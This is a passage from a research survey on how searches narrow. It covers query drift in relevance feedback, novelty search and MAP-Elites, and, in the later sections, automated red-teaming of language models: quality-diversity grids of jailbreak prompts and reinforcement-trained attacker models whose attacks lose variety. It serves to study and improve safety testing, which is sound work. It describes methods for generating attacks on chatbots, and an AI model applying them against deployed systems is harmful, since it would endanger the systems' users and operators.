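This example shows *query drift*, in which rewriting the query adds the wrong words and so changes what the search is about. Kurland, Lee and Domshlak (2006), in *Better than the Real Thing?*, attribute drift to irrelevant documents among the first results. They distinguish it from poor "aspect recall", where whole parts of what the user wants are missing from those results. This can happen because the engine takes only the few documents most similar to a short and possibly incomplete query.

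Feedback can then narrow the search towards one part of the topic, even if every early result is relevant. Suppose the top two conversations are both about drug withdrawal, and each contains "withdrawal" twice and "opioid" three times. The new query has weights of 2.5 and 2.25 for these words. A conversation that mentions withdrawal twice in connection with antidepressants now scores 5, while one that mentions withdrawal once and opioids twice scores 7. Under the original query they scored 2 and 1, so feedback has reversed their order.

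Researchers use "aspect" in two senses, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *Iterative Search using Query Aspects*, Singh and Croft (2016) give the example of "painting on wood", where a relevant document should cover both painting and wood. A search that no longer covers wood has drifted off topic. They also use the word for different subtopics or interpretations of a query, where a document can be relevant by covering just one. Only the loss of this second kind of aspect resembles a missed cluster.

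### Failures on 45 topics

*Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) reports the results of a six-week workshop in the summer of 2003, where 28 people from 12 organisations investigated why search engines fail. The participants ran eight systems from seven research groups on 150 topics. Each topic was a written description of what a user wants, for which assessors had already identified relevant documents. The participants then analysed 45 topics by hand, spending 11 to 40 person-hours on each.

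The systems generally retrieved different documents for a topic but failed for the same reason, with the same aspect missing from all their top results. So a searcher who tries a second engine may get new documents with the same gap. The participants had chosen topics on which the systems scored below average and differed widely, so the 45 topics don't show how common such failures are. Harman and Buckley recommend that engines learn to recognise when the retrieved documents lack part of the topic, which suggests that many of the missing aspects are of the "wood" kind.

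The workshop also ran controlled experiments on pseudo-relevance feedback. Its main measure was *average precision*, which scores each relevant document by the share of results down to its rank that are relevant, or zero if the engine missed it, and then averages these scores. Feedback raised average precision by roughly 10% to 20% in each system when averaged over topics, though it greatly improved the results for some topics and worsened them for others.

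One experiment removed every irrelevant document from the feedback set before rewriting the query, as a perfect filter would. The best average score for one system, Sabir, was 0.370, compared with 0.226 for its ordinary feedback. Part of this gain may come from the feedback documents themselves, which tend to rank high after the rewrite and count towards the score. Even when the feedback set contained only relevant documents, taking words from certain ones worsened every system's results. A narrower query could explain this, but so could long documents mostly about something else.

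In another experiment, each system built its new query from the first results of the others. Very often it did better with another system's documents than with its own. This suggests that a system's own top results can be a poor basis for its next query, although the number of relevant documents among them did not explain the differences in performance.

### Staying close to the original query

One remedy is to give the user's original query more weight. In the bank example, α would have to exceed 4.5 to put C back above D. This would only restore the original order, with the money conversations A and B still first. More weight on the original query limits the damage from feedback but can't resolve an ambiguity already in the query.

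RM3, a standard method of pseudo-relevance feedback, has this safeguard built in. It gives each word *t* the weight

$$P(t) = \lambda P(t \mid q) + (1-\lambda)P(t \mid R)$$

where the first probability comes from the query and the second from the feedback documents. Singh and Croft tried many settings of a similar weight for their own method, and the best one put 0.8 on the original query.

In *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*, Zighelnic and Kurland (2008) instead fuse the results of the original and rewritten queries. One simple way is to divide each document's score by the highest in its list, then add its two scaled scores. In the example, C then gets 1.01 and D 0.87, so C is ahead again. Zighelnic and Kurland report that fusion did significantly better than the original query alone and was more robust than the rewritten one. F still scores zero because neither query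 matches it.

An engine can also decide topic by topic whether to use feedback at all. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, in *A Framework for Selective Query Expansion*, compare the language of the results from the original and rewritten queries, and return to the original results when the rewritten query seems to have strayed from the topic. Harman and Buckley, however, thought that nobody yet knew how to pick the right approach for each topic, despite many efforts.

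### Bringing in other parts of the topic

The remedies so far pull the search back. To widen it, the engine needs feedback from documents that differ from one another. Shen and Zhai (2005), in *Active Feedback in Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, compared three ways of choosing six documents for a user to judge:

- the top six
- every fourth document, so the 1st, 5th, 9th and so on up to the 21st
- one representative from each of six clusters among the top results

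The experiments used 48 topics from one collection and 92 from another, with existing relevance labels in place of a user's judgments. Feedback on the top six documents consistently led to worse final results than feedback on either varied set. The engine learned more from the varied sets even though they contained fewer relevant documents. In the bank example, a reviewer who judges only the top two documents sees A and B and has nothing relevant to learn from, but if she skips one document, she sees A and C.

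Shen and Zhai's engine updated the query using only the relevant documents, so their result doesn't depend on learning from irrelevant ones. But the six varied documents all came from the upper part of the first ranking, so they can't cover any part of the topic that is missing there.

Kurland and colleagues group each document in the collection with its nearest neighbours before any search, so that a document that shares few words with the query can still enter the results if its neighbours match. Their method repeats the search several times, which increases the risk of drift, so they limit the number of rounds and mix the original query's score back in. They found significant gains in average precision and recall over a search without feedback.

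Singh and Croft also search repeatedly. Their program selects up to 50 words from the top ten documents, adds each one separately to the original query, and runs all the new queries. It repeats this until no new words appear, then adds the best ten to the original query. In one version, the program favors words that cover vocabulary the words already chosen do not. Over 250 topics, this version had an average precision of 0.277, compared with 0.267 with an ordinary choice of words, 0.256 with a single round, and 0.250 with RM3.

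So repeating the search and choosing varied words contributed about equally to most of the gain over a single round. The figures may be somewhat high, because Singh and Croft don't describe using separate topics to choose their settings. They also didn't count how many subtopics the final results covered.

### Screening the feedback documents

Researchers have long tried to remove bad documents from the feedback set. In *Improving Automatic Query Expansion*, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1998) refined the set first with hand-written Boolean conditions, then with an automatic method based on which words tend to occur together. They reported that refining the set often prevented drift and gave substantial gains, and that the automatic method was competitive with the best manual one.

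Otero and Parapar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, give this job to a language model. The model reads each of the top documents (between 5 and 100, depending on the settings) and judges whether it is relevant to the query. RM3 then uses only the accepted ones. They tested Llama 3.1, a general model with eight billion parameters, and MonoT5, a smaller model trained specifically to judge relevance. They chose the settings on one group of topics and measured average precision on another:

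| Method | AP news | Robust04 news | WT10G web pages | DL-20 web passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.221 | 0.183 | 0.152 | 0.329 |
| RM3, no screening | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.337 |
| RM3, Llama screening | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.372 |
| RM3, MonoT5 screening | 0.298 | 0.232 | 0.204 | 0.394 |
| RM3, Llama with full instructions | 0.334 | 0.239 | 0.212 | not tested |
| RM3, perfect screening | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.283 | 0.435 |

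Llama's gains over unscreened RM3 were modest when it was given only the short query, and statistically significant in only two of the four collections. They were much larger when it was also given the human assessors' instructions on what counts as relevant. With these, it closed between 42% and 52% of the gap between no screening and perfect screening, and Otero and Parapar found that feedback harmed results on far fewer topics. A reviewer who uses such a screen should therefore describe what she wants at length, even if her query is one word. RM3 was not given the instructions, so some of the gain comes from the extra information and not from screening.

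Other recent methods have a language model write new query text instead. Otero and Parapar warn that such text can contain terms that don't occur in the collection and so cause more drift. They cite *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether screening also stops narrowing

Screening directly addresses drift, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent narrowing. The model judges each document separately, so ten conversations about opioid withdrawal would all pass, and the new query would still lean towards opioids. Screening also can't add documents that the first search didn't retrieve.

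Albishre (2026), in *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, measured how much a first search leaves out. Across 97 queries on web passages, the top ten results of a standard word-matching engine contained 7.2% of the relevant passages, and the top 100 contained 34.4%. Even a perfect screen of the top 100 would therefore miss about two thirds of the relevant passages.

Albishre puts more emphasis on the finding that 79% of the relevant passages in the top 100 were outside the top ten. But the top 100 contained about 27 relevant passages per query, so even a perfect ranking would have left at least 63% of them outside the top ten. The more useful finding is that lower-ranked relevant passages shared fewer words with the query. Those in the top ten contained 76% of the query's words on average, and those ranked 51st to 100th contained 60%. A screen that lets the engine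 safely use documents from further down might therefore bring in other vocabulary and reduce narrowing indirectly. Albishre didn't test this, since the study measured the quality of the feedback documents and not of the searches that would follow.

Otero and Parapar's results can't answer the question either, because average precision barely reflects narrowing. For example, if a search for the reviewer's 400 dangerous answers ranks all 280 dose errors first and never finds the other two groups, its average precision is 0.70. A search that finds all 400, with 65% of its results relevant throughout the ranking, scores only about 0.65.

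An experiment from the 2003 workshop suggests that this is a practical problem. The participants grouped the top 100 documents for each topic into clusters and took feedback only from the cluster with the most relevant documents. In all five systems tested, average precision was 9% to 44% higher than with ordinary feedback. The chosen cluster probably contained fewer irrelevant documents, which would explain much of the gain, but the scores showed no harm from relying on one cluster.

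Harman and Buckley suggest a more direct test: comparing the rankings before and after feedback using only documents that match one aspect of the topic. This would show whether the new query had moved towards or away from that aspect. The reviewer could use it to check whether feedback on dose errors was pushing the stopped drugs down her list, but she couldn't use it for failure types she doesn't yet know about.

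## Experiments with novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms

Relevance feedback pulls a search towards its early results. Some researchers in evolutionary computation instead reward a search for producing results that differ from its earlier ones.

An evolutionary search starts with a population of random candidates, scores each one, and builds the next generation from slightly altered copies (mutations) of the highest scorers. The score, or fitness, normally measures how close a candidate is to a goal, so the search concentrates on whatever has worked best so far.

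Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced fitness with novelty:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the candidate's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* behaviours most similar to it in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it first appears. The score does not depend on success, and the program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

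The formula resembles farthest-first selection, but a novelty search has to create its candidates rather than pick them from an existing pool. Nobody knows in advance which mutation will lead to a new behaviour.

### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze, with a neural network steering the robot and evolution altering the network. In one version of the program, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the goal when time ran out. In another, it scored by novelty, based on the squared distance between its final position and those of other robots. A third version gave out scores at random. Each version had 40 runs in each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 robots per run:

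| Scoring rule | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

(The paper later gives four instead of three for closeness in the hard maze.) In the medium maze, the goal-directed search also needed an average of 56,334 robots, about three times the 18,274 that novelty search needed.

The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal. The real route passes through areas farther from the goal in a straight line, so a robot partway along it scores lower than one at the end of a dead end. The goal-directed search therefore keeps mutating the robots in the dead end and drops the others. Under the novelty rule, a robot whose nearest neighbours are all within one unit scores at most 1, while a robot 20 units from its nearest neighbours scores 400, even if it has moved away from the goal.

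Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to mislead a goal-directed search, so the run counts don't show how often real problems mislead one. Each maze also has only one goal, whereas someone looking for rare cases wants to find several groups. The robots' final positions are more relevant to that aim. In typical runs, novelty search spread the robots fairly evenly over the maze, while the goal-directed search bunched them around the dead ends.

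Novelty search did much worse after Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. It solved this version in only five of 100 runs, and the goal-directed search solved it in two. A robot could now score as novel by stopping at a new spot in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

Doncieux and colleagues (2019) use a model in *Novelty search* to argue that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviours. This is useful because a program can't sample behaviours directly. But if the interesting behaviours fill only 1% of the space, about 99% of the attempts will eventually go elsewhere. A red-teamer who rewarded only novelty would have this problem, since most of the new answers a chatbot can give are harmless.

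Lehman and Stanley later proposed one correction, which sets a candidate's novelty to zero unless it meets a minimum standard. For the red-teamer, the standard could be that a judge considers the answer at least slightly harmful.

### Choosing what counts as behaviour

Novelty search spreads its attempts only over the features that someone chose to record. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) varied these features and kept the task the same. Each candidate consisted of four points that started in one corner of a 100 by 100 grid, and the goal was to move the first point to the opposite corner. When the program recorded only the first point, it needed 63,440 candidates on average to reach the goal. When it also recorded two of the other points, which were irrelevant to the goal, 21 of 70 runs failed within the limit of two million candidates.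 With all three irrelevant points recorded, 29 runs failed.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then had the program treat certain pairs of positions as the same behaviour, as if the grid were folded. Folding it along the diagonal from start to goal pairs positions with identical prospects, and this cut the average to 27,427 candidates. Folding it along the other diagonal leaves just as many distinct behaviours but pairs the start with the goal, and only six of 70 runs succeeded. Lehman and Stanley saw a similar effect when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which could make robots on opposite sides of the goal look identical. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

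Coarse descriptions can also slow a search. In the grid experiments, performance fell once a cell was wider than a single mutation could cross, because nothing guides the search within a cell. Broad categories of AI failure might similarly slow red-teaming when each mutation makes only a small change to a prompt.

One of Lehman and Stanley's results seems to contradict the finding about irrelevant features. They recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run, which gives 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as before. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that a robot's earlier positions in the hard maze are so closely related to its last one that the extra numbers add little. In the medium maze the relation is weaker, and recording only the final position worked better than recording eight. A star-shaped maze gave the opposite result, and they could only speculate about why.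 They conclude that finding a good description of behaviour may be as hard as solving the original problem.

### Keeping the best find in each cell

Novelty search ignores how good a find is. Quality-diversity algorithms look for finds that are both good and different from one another. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

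1. Choose a performance score and the features in which finds should differ. Divide each feature into ranges or categories, so that together they form a grid.
2. Generate some random candidates, test them, and keep the best one in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate its occupant.
4. Test the new candidate to find its cell and its score.
5. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the occupant, which it then replaces. Return to step 3.

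Step 3 gives every filled cell the same chance of being picked for mutation, whether it has produced one hit or a thousand. This limits how far a search can concentrate on one kind of find, as long as the cells separate the kinds that matter.

A cell can stay empty because no possible candidate belongs there or because the search failed to find one, so an empty cell in a red-teaming grid is weak evidence that the model is safe in that respect.

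Researchers usually judge the finished grid by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of cells that are occupied, and the *quality-diversity score* (QD-score) is the sum of the occupants' scores. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines both for attacks on language models.

Suppose the chatbot reviewer starts writing test questions herself. Her grid crosses the topic (doses, stopping a drug, fasting) with the person asking (patient, parent, carer), so it has nine cells. A judge program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it is. She begins with a parent's question about doses that scores 0.9 and a patient's that scores 0.6. Four mutations might then go like this:

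| New question | Score | What happens | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting grid) | | | 2/9 | 1.5 |
| Doses, parent | 0.8 | Discarded, since 0.9 is higher | 2/9 | 1.5 |
| Doses, patient | 0.7 | Replaces 0.6 | 2/9 | 1.6 |
| Stopping a drug, patient | 0.2 | Fills an empty cell | 3/9 | 1.8 |
| Stopping a drug, carer | 0.8 | Fills an empty cell | 4/9 | 2.6 |

If the last question is a mutation of the one before it, the search reached a serious failure through an attempt that scored only 0.2, which a greedy search would have dropped. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, and they suggest that one reason is its ability to reach good solutions through low-scoring ones.

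A search that found 240 dose errors in answers to parents would cover one of the nine cells and have a QD-score of at most 1. But coverage counts the answer that scored 0.2 the same as the one that scored 0.8, so a well-covered grid may contain few failures. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average score per filled cell, which is 0.65 at the end of the example.

### Grids of AI failures

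*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied MAP-Elites to prompts that make language models misbehave. Its grid for safety tests has one axis for the category of harm and another for the attack style, the general way a prompt presents its request. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the program picks a stored prompt and a destination cell for the next one, and a preference model compares prompts. The method assumes that a prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* reports that Meta used the method to find adversarial prompts for its Llama 3 models.

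The *Rainbow Teaming* paper lists several limitations. The grid's size caps the number of prompts a run can produce, though the cap still allows hundreds. The method also needs a lot of computation and is less likely than a targeted search to find a prompt for one specific behaviour.

Wang and colleagues train models to write attacks, instead of only storing and rewriting prompts. Their grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles has 154 cells. At each step, the program chooses a cell and has one of four attacker models write a prompt for it. The attacker's reward is the product of three probabilities from judge models: that the answer is unsafe, that it belongs to the requested category, and that the prompt has the requested style. If an answer has a 0.9 probability of being unsafe but only a 0.05 probability of being in the right category, the reward is less than 0.05. The archive keeps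 several strong prompts per cell for further training.

They compared this method, QDRT, with others on three language models from 2024. Each entry below gives coverage, then the QD-score out of a possible 154:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of past successes | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
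| Attacker rewarded for harm only | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets, which samples prompts in proportion to reward | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| Attacker trained on examples to write for a requested cell | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

QDRT leads mainly because it fills more cells. On Llama, its average score per filled cell is about 0.69, compared with 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for the attacker rewarded only for harm. Its average is the lowest of the three on Gemma and the highest on Qwen. The lower averages on Llama and Gemma may be because the cells that only QDRT filled are the hardest.

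Much of the coverage comes from simply asking for a particular cell. The attacker in the fifth row learned from examples labelled by cell, with no reward training, and covered at least as much of the grid as GFlowNets. GFlowNets and the attacker rewarded for harm had no information about the grid, so comparing them by grid coverage favours QDRT. The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is also uneven, because Rainbow Teaming started from a basic set of prompts that covered 11% to 13% of the cells, while the trained attackers started from an enriched set that covered 32% to 37%.

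QDRT might also have learned to exploit its judge models without producing real variety. To check this, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles. QDRT's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10% but were still 25% to 34% higher than those of GFlowNets. However, the second model chose from the same 11 styles, and the researchers kept the original harm scores. The check supports the style labels but doesn't test whether the list of styles is good.

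Two successors also use archives with labelled cells. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the grid of risks and styles to agents that use tools, where a series of actions can lead to a harmful outcome, not just a harmful answer. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves general strategies instead of the wording of prompts. Its search space is smaller, but each cell has a readable label that helps defenders sort the finds.

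### Failures that the grid doesn't separate

A grid produces variety only along the axes chosen for it, and the *Rainbow Teaming* paper acknowledges that its features are fixed in advance. This could lose one of the reviewer's three failure types. In the classification that Wang and colleagues use, wrong doses and advice to stop a drug would probably both count as "specialized advice", which includes medical advice. Each cell has one place, so if both prompts had the same style, a dose error that scores 0.9 would replace an answer advising someone to stop a drug that scores 0.8, and the search would delete a failure type it had already found. The fasting answers would probably survive, because the classification lists disordered eating under self-harm.

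Keeping several prompts per cell makes such losses less likely, but enough strong dose errors could still push out everything else.

A full grid can also contain the same weakness many times. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, expect the best solutions in different cells to have much in common and to lie in a small part of the search space. This makes the search easier, and Rainbow Teaming relies on a similar overlap when it adapts a prompt from one cell to another. But 154 filled cells could then reflect the same fault in 154 settings, and coverage would not reveal this.

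Adding axes is an obvious response, but each one multiplies the number of cells. A third axis with ten values would turn the 154 cells into 1,540, and two more like it would make 154,000. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) avoids this exponential growth by replacing the regular grid with a tessellation whose number of regions the user can choose. This keeps the archive manageable when there are many axes, but someone still has to specify the axes.

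Other methods don't use a grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into species by the similarity of their text, so a group can form that nobody listed beforehand. However, prompts with very different wording may still be the same attack, as Wang and colleagues point out. In their experiments, GFlowNets, which encouraged variety only in the prompts' embeddings, left 20% to 26% of the grid empty. This suggests that varied text doesn't guarantee variety in the listed risks and styles, but it doesn't show how well either approach finds failure types that aren't on the list.

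*QD-Rec* (2026) tests an archive that can keep growing, but it searches for recommendations rather than attacks. A language model compares each new recommendation with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is different enough to add. The archive grew throughout the runs, but the average embedding distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. *QD-Rec* suggests that later entries were probably distinct ideas within the region that the archive already spanned. An open-ended archive can therefore fill up with entries close to its early ones.

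However, the first find from a new region barely changes the average distance. If 100 entries are all 0.5 apart and the search adds one that is 1.0 from each of them, the average rises only to 0.51. The curve could therefore look flat even if the search had made a few finds of the kind the reviewer wants.

Wang and colleagues also suggest learning the descriptors from human feedback or arranging them in a hierarchy, but they leave to future work how far their results depend on the classification. This could be tested by merging two known failure types into a single cell, running the search, and counting how often both are still in the archive at the end. Silcock and Löwe ran a comparable test for classifiers by leaving known groups out of the starting set.

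## Experiments with trained attackers that narrow to a few attacks

An archive keeps an unusual find even if the search later stops producing anything like it. Many red-teaming systems have no archive. They train one language model, the attacker, to make another fail, and the variety of their attacks depends on what the attacker still tends to write.

Perez and colleagues introduced this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). As *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes it, the attacker writes test inputs, the target model answers them, and an evaluator decides which answers are failures. In the simplest version, developers generate many inputs and keep those that cause failures. More elaborate versions also train the attacker on the evaluator's verdicts, for example by *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to write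 whatever earned a high reward.

### Why a reward for success favours repetition

Several recent attackers learn by a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request. In the simplest case, each attack earns a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attack more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

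$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If a share *p* of the group succeeds, every success has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and every failure has −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). For a group of 16 attacks, this gives:

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
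| 12 | 0.6 | −1.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | −3.9 |
| 16 | 0 | (no failures) |

The formula does not take into account how similar the attacks are, so four copies of one attack count as much as four different ones. Early in training, the rare successes are strongly reinforced, which favours whatever kind of attack happens to work first. Later, when most attacks succeed, the few failures are strongly penalised. An unfamiliar kind of attack is more likely to fail than a practised one, so training then discourages trying something new. Once all 16 attacks succeed, the advantage is zero, and the group does not push the attacker to change even if all 16 are the same.

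Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model, which should preserve some variety, but the penalty can be very weak. Tava used a weight of 0.005. Suppose training with the plain success reward reached its optimum at that weight, and one attack succeeded 10 percentage points more often than another. The ratio of the first attack's probability to the second's would grow by a factor of *e*^20, or nearly 500 million, though real training stops long before that point.

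### Attack diversity retention

Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) had reported that an attacker lost diversity when they trained it alongside a defender. Tava's first study, with three runs and a success-only reward, was meant to reproduce this result. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker received two updates, then the defender received one that trained it to refuse attacks that had worked. The attacker's instructions described no strategies, so it had to choose its own.

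To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. For each request *b*, let *d_b(u)* be the average embedding distance between all pairs of attacks after *u* updates. *Attack diversity retention*, or ADR, compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks for each request are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, for an ADR of 0.60. A fresh set of attacks from the same attacker gave 0.61.

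The table shows ADR, followed by the share of requests for which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original defender:

| Attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 4% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
| 8 | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| 16 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| 24 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

Variety did not fall steadily. ADR stayed above 1 for the first eight updates in the first run and reached 1.66 after two updates in the second. A developer who measured only the early updates might have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied. Success rates didn't reveal the later narrowing either, since by the end of every run at least one of the eight attacks succeeded for every request.

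Tava also used a program to sort the successful training attacks into seven broad strategy families. After the last update, the largest family accounted for 79%, 63% and 32% of successes in the three runs. In the third run, four families each accounted for 17% to 32% of successes, yet the ADR was almost the same as in the first run. An ADR of about 0.6 can therefore mean that the attacker has concentrated on one strategy or that its attacks have become more alike within several strategies.

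The attackers switched to a different family of attacks during training. The family that produced 65% of the untrained attackers' successes accounted for only 16% of successes in the last three updates. The family that came to dominate had produced none of the untrained attackers' successes, although there were only 20 of those. In the first run, the new family took a lasting lead at update 7, before ADR first fell below 0.75 at update 12. In the other two runs, it took a lasting lead at updates 17 and 18, after ADR had first fallen below 0.75 at updates 10 and 11. The switch therefore can't explain all of the narrowing.

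Part of the decline in ADR is due to length. Longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding, and the attacks became 1.2 to 2.1 times as long during training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The uncertainty intervals were all below 1 but extended above 0.75, the threshold Tava had chosen in advance for calling an attacker less diverse. Most attacks were not close copies, although the share of near-duplicates, with a similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 5% to 13–21%.

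### Where the narrowing begins

To look for the cause of the narrowing, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three versions. One repeated the original training, another kept the defender frozen, and the last halved the attacker's learning rate, so that each update changed it less. There was one run of each:

| | Defender also trained | Defender frozen | Half learning rate |
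|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen than when the defender was also being trained. If narrowing happened mainly because the defender learned to block most attacks, leaving only a few that worked, the attacker facing the frozen defender should have stayed more varied. By update 24, the two attackers were almost equally varied, so training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it.

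Halving the learning rate also helped less than it seemed to. The slower attacker kept nearly all its variety for 12 updates, but by then only 16% of its attacks succeeded. Tava therefore also compared the attackers at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.93 with a trained defender, 0.68 with a frozen one and 0.75 with the halved learning rate. Each average comes from only one to four measurements.

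Each version was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The versions with trained and frozen defenders had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 after those updates. The attacker facing the frozen defender also happened to receive two unusually large early updates, which may have made it narrow sooner. Its ADR of 0.496 after 12 updates is still well below the range of 0.70 to 0.89 for the four runs with a trained defender across both studies.

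The successful attacks give the clearest sign of where narrowing begins. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. The new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded than if it had failed. This difference was about the same whether the defender was frozen or had just been updated. In all 72 updates of the first study, successful attacks were also more similar to one another than attacks in general were. An attacker that learns to imitate its successes therefore learns from a narrower set of attacks than it wrote.

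Tava also tracked the most common four-word opening at each update. With a trained defender, 83% to 88% of attacks used the most common opening in the last four updates. Over the last six updates, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The attacker had largely abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time, much as the red-teamer in the earlier calculation nearly dropped its less successful family.

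The training advantages followed the pattern in the table for groups of 16. Attacks with the common opening had positive advantages around updates 9 to 14. From update 17, their average advantage was close to zero, while attacks without that opening had averages of −0.12 to −0.18 until update 21. The attacker first learned to repeat the common pattern and then to avoid the alternatives. It also used the pattern across requests, and the average distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.136. ADR does not measure this narrowing because it only compares attacks on the same request.

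These results fit the idea that rewarding success causes narrowing, but they don't prove it. Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely, and no version used a different reward. In the three earlier runs, a family overrepresented among the successes did not reliably gain a larger share at the next update (correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). An attacker may also get better at a pattern with practice, so repetition may explain some of the higher success rate.

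The evidence from both studies is also narrow. They have one author and use one pair of fairly small models, one automated judge and one embedding, and no person checked the attacks. Each defender update took only about 12 training steps, so a defender that learned faster might have had a larger effect.

### Paying for difference

An obvious remedy is to reward variety as well as success. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a novelty objective, and Beutel and colleagues (2024) reward attacks that differ from past attempts, as Tava summarises the two methods. A simple reward of this type is

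$$R(x) = \text{success}(x) + \lambda \cdot \text{novelty}(x)$$

where novelty is the distance from the most similar earlier attack, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose a practised attack succeeds 40% of the time and has a novelty of 0.05, while an unfamiliar attack succeeds 30% of the time and has a novelty of 0.6. The attacker could also write harmless text unrelated to anything it has tried, which never succeeds but has a novelty of 1. The average rewards are:

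| Weight λ | Practised attack | Unfamiliar attack | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With these invented numbers, the unfamiliar attack earns the most only if λ is between about 0.18 and 0.75. Below that range the attacker repeats itself, and above it the attacker does better by not attacking. The best range also shifts during training, because success rates change and each attack becomes less novel once used.

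The two methods also differ in what they compare. According to *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Hong and colleagues' attacker chooses what harm to seek as part of its search, so its measured variety mixes changes of subject with changes of attack. Beutel and colleagues fix the harmful request and remove its influence from the embedding before they measure similarity. In the chatbot example, a novelty bonus like Hong and colleagues' could reward the attacker for using the same trick to ask about ibuprofen instead of paracetamol, while one like Beutel and colleagues' is designed to ignore that change.

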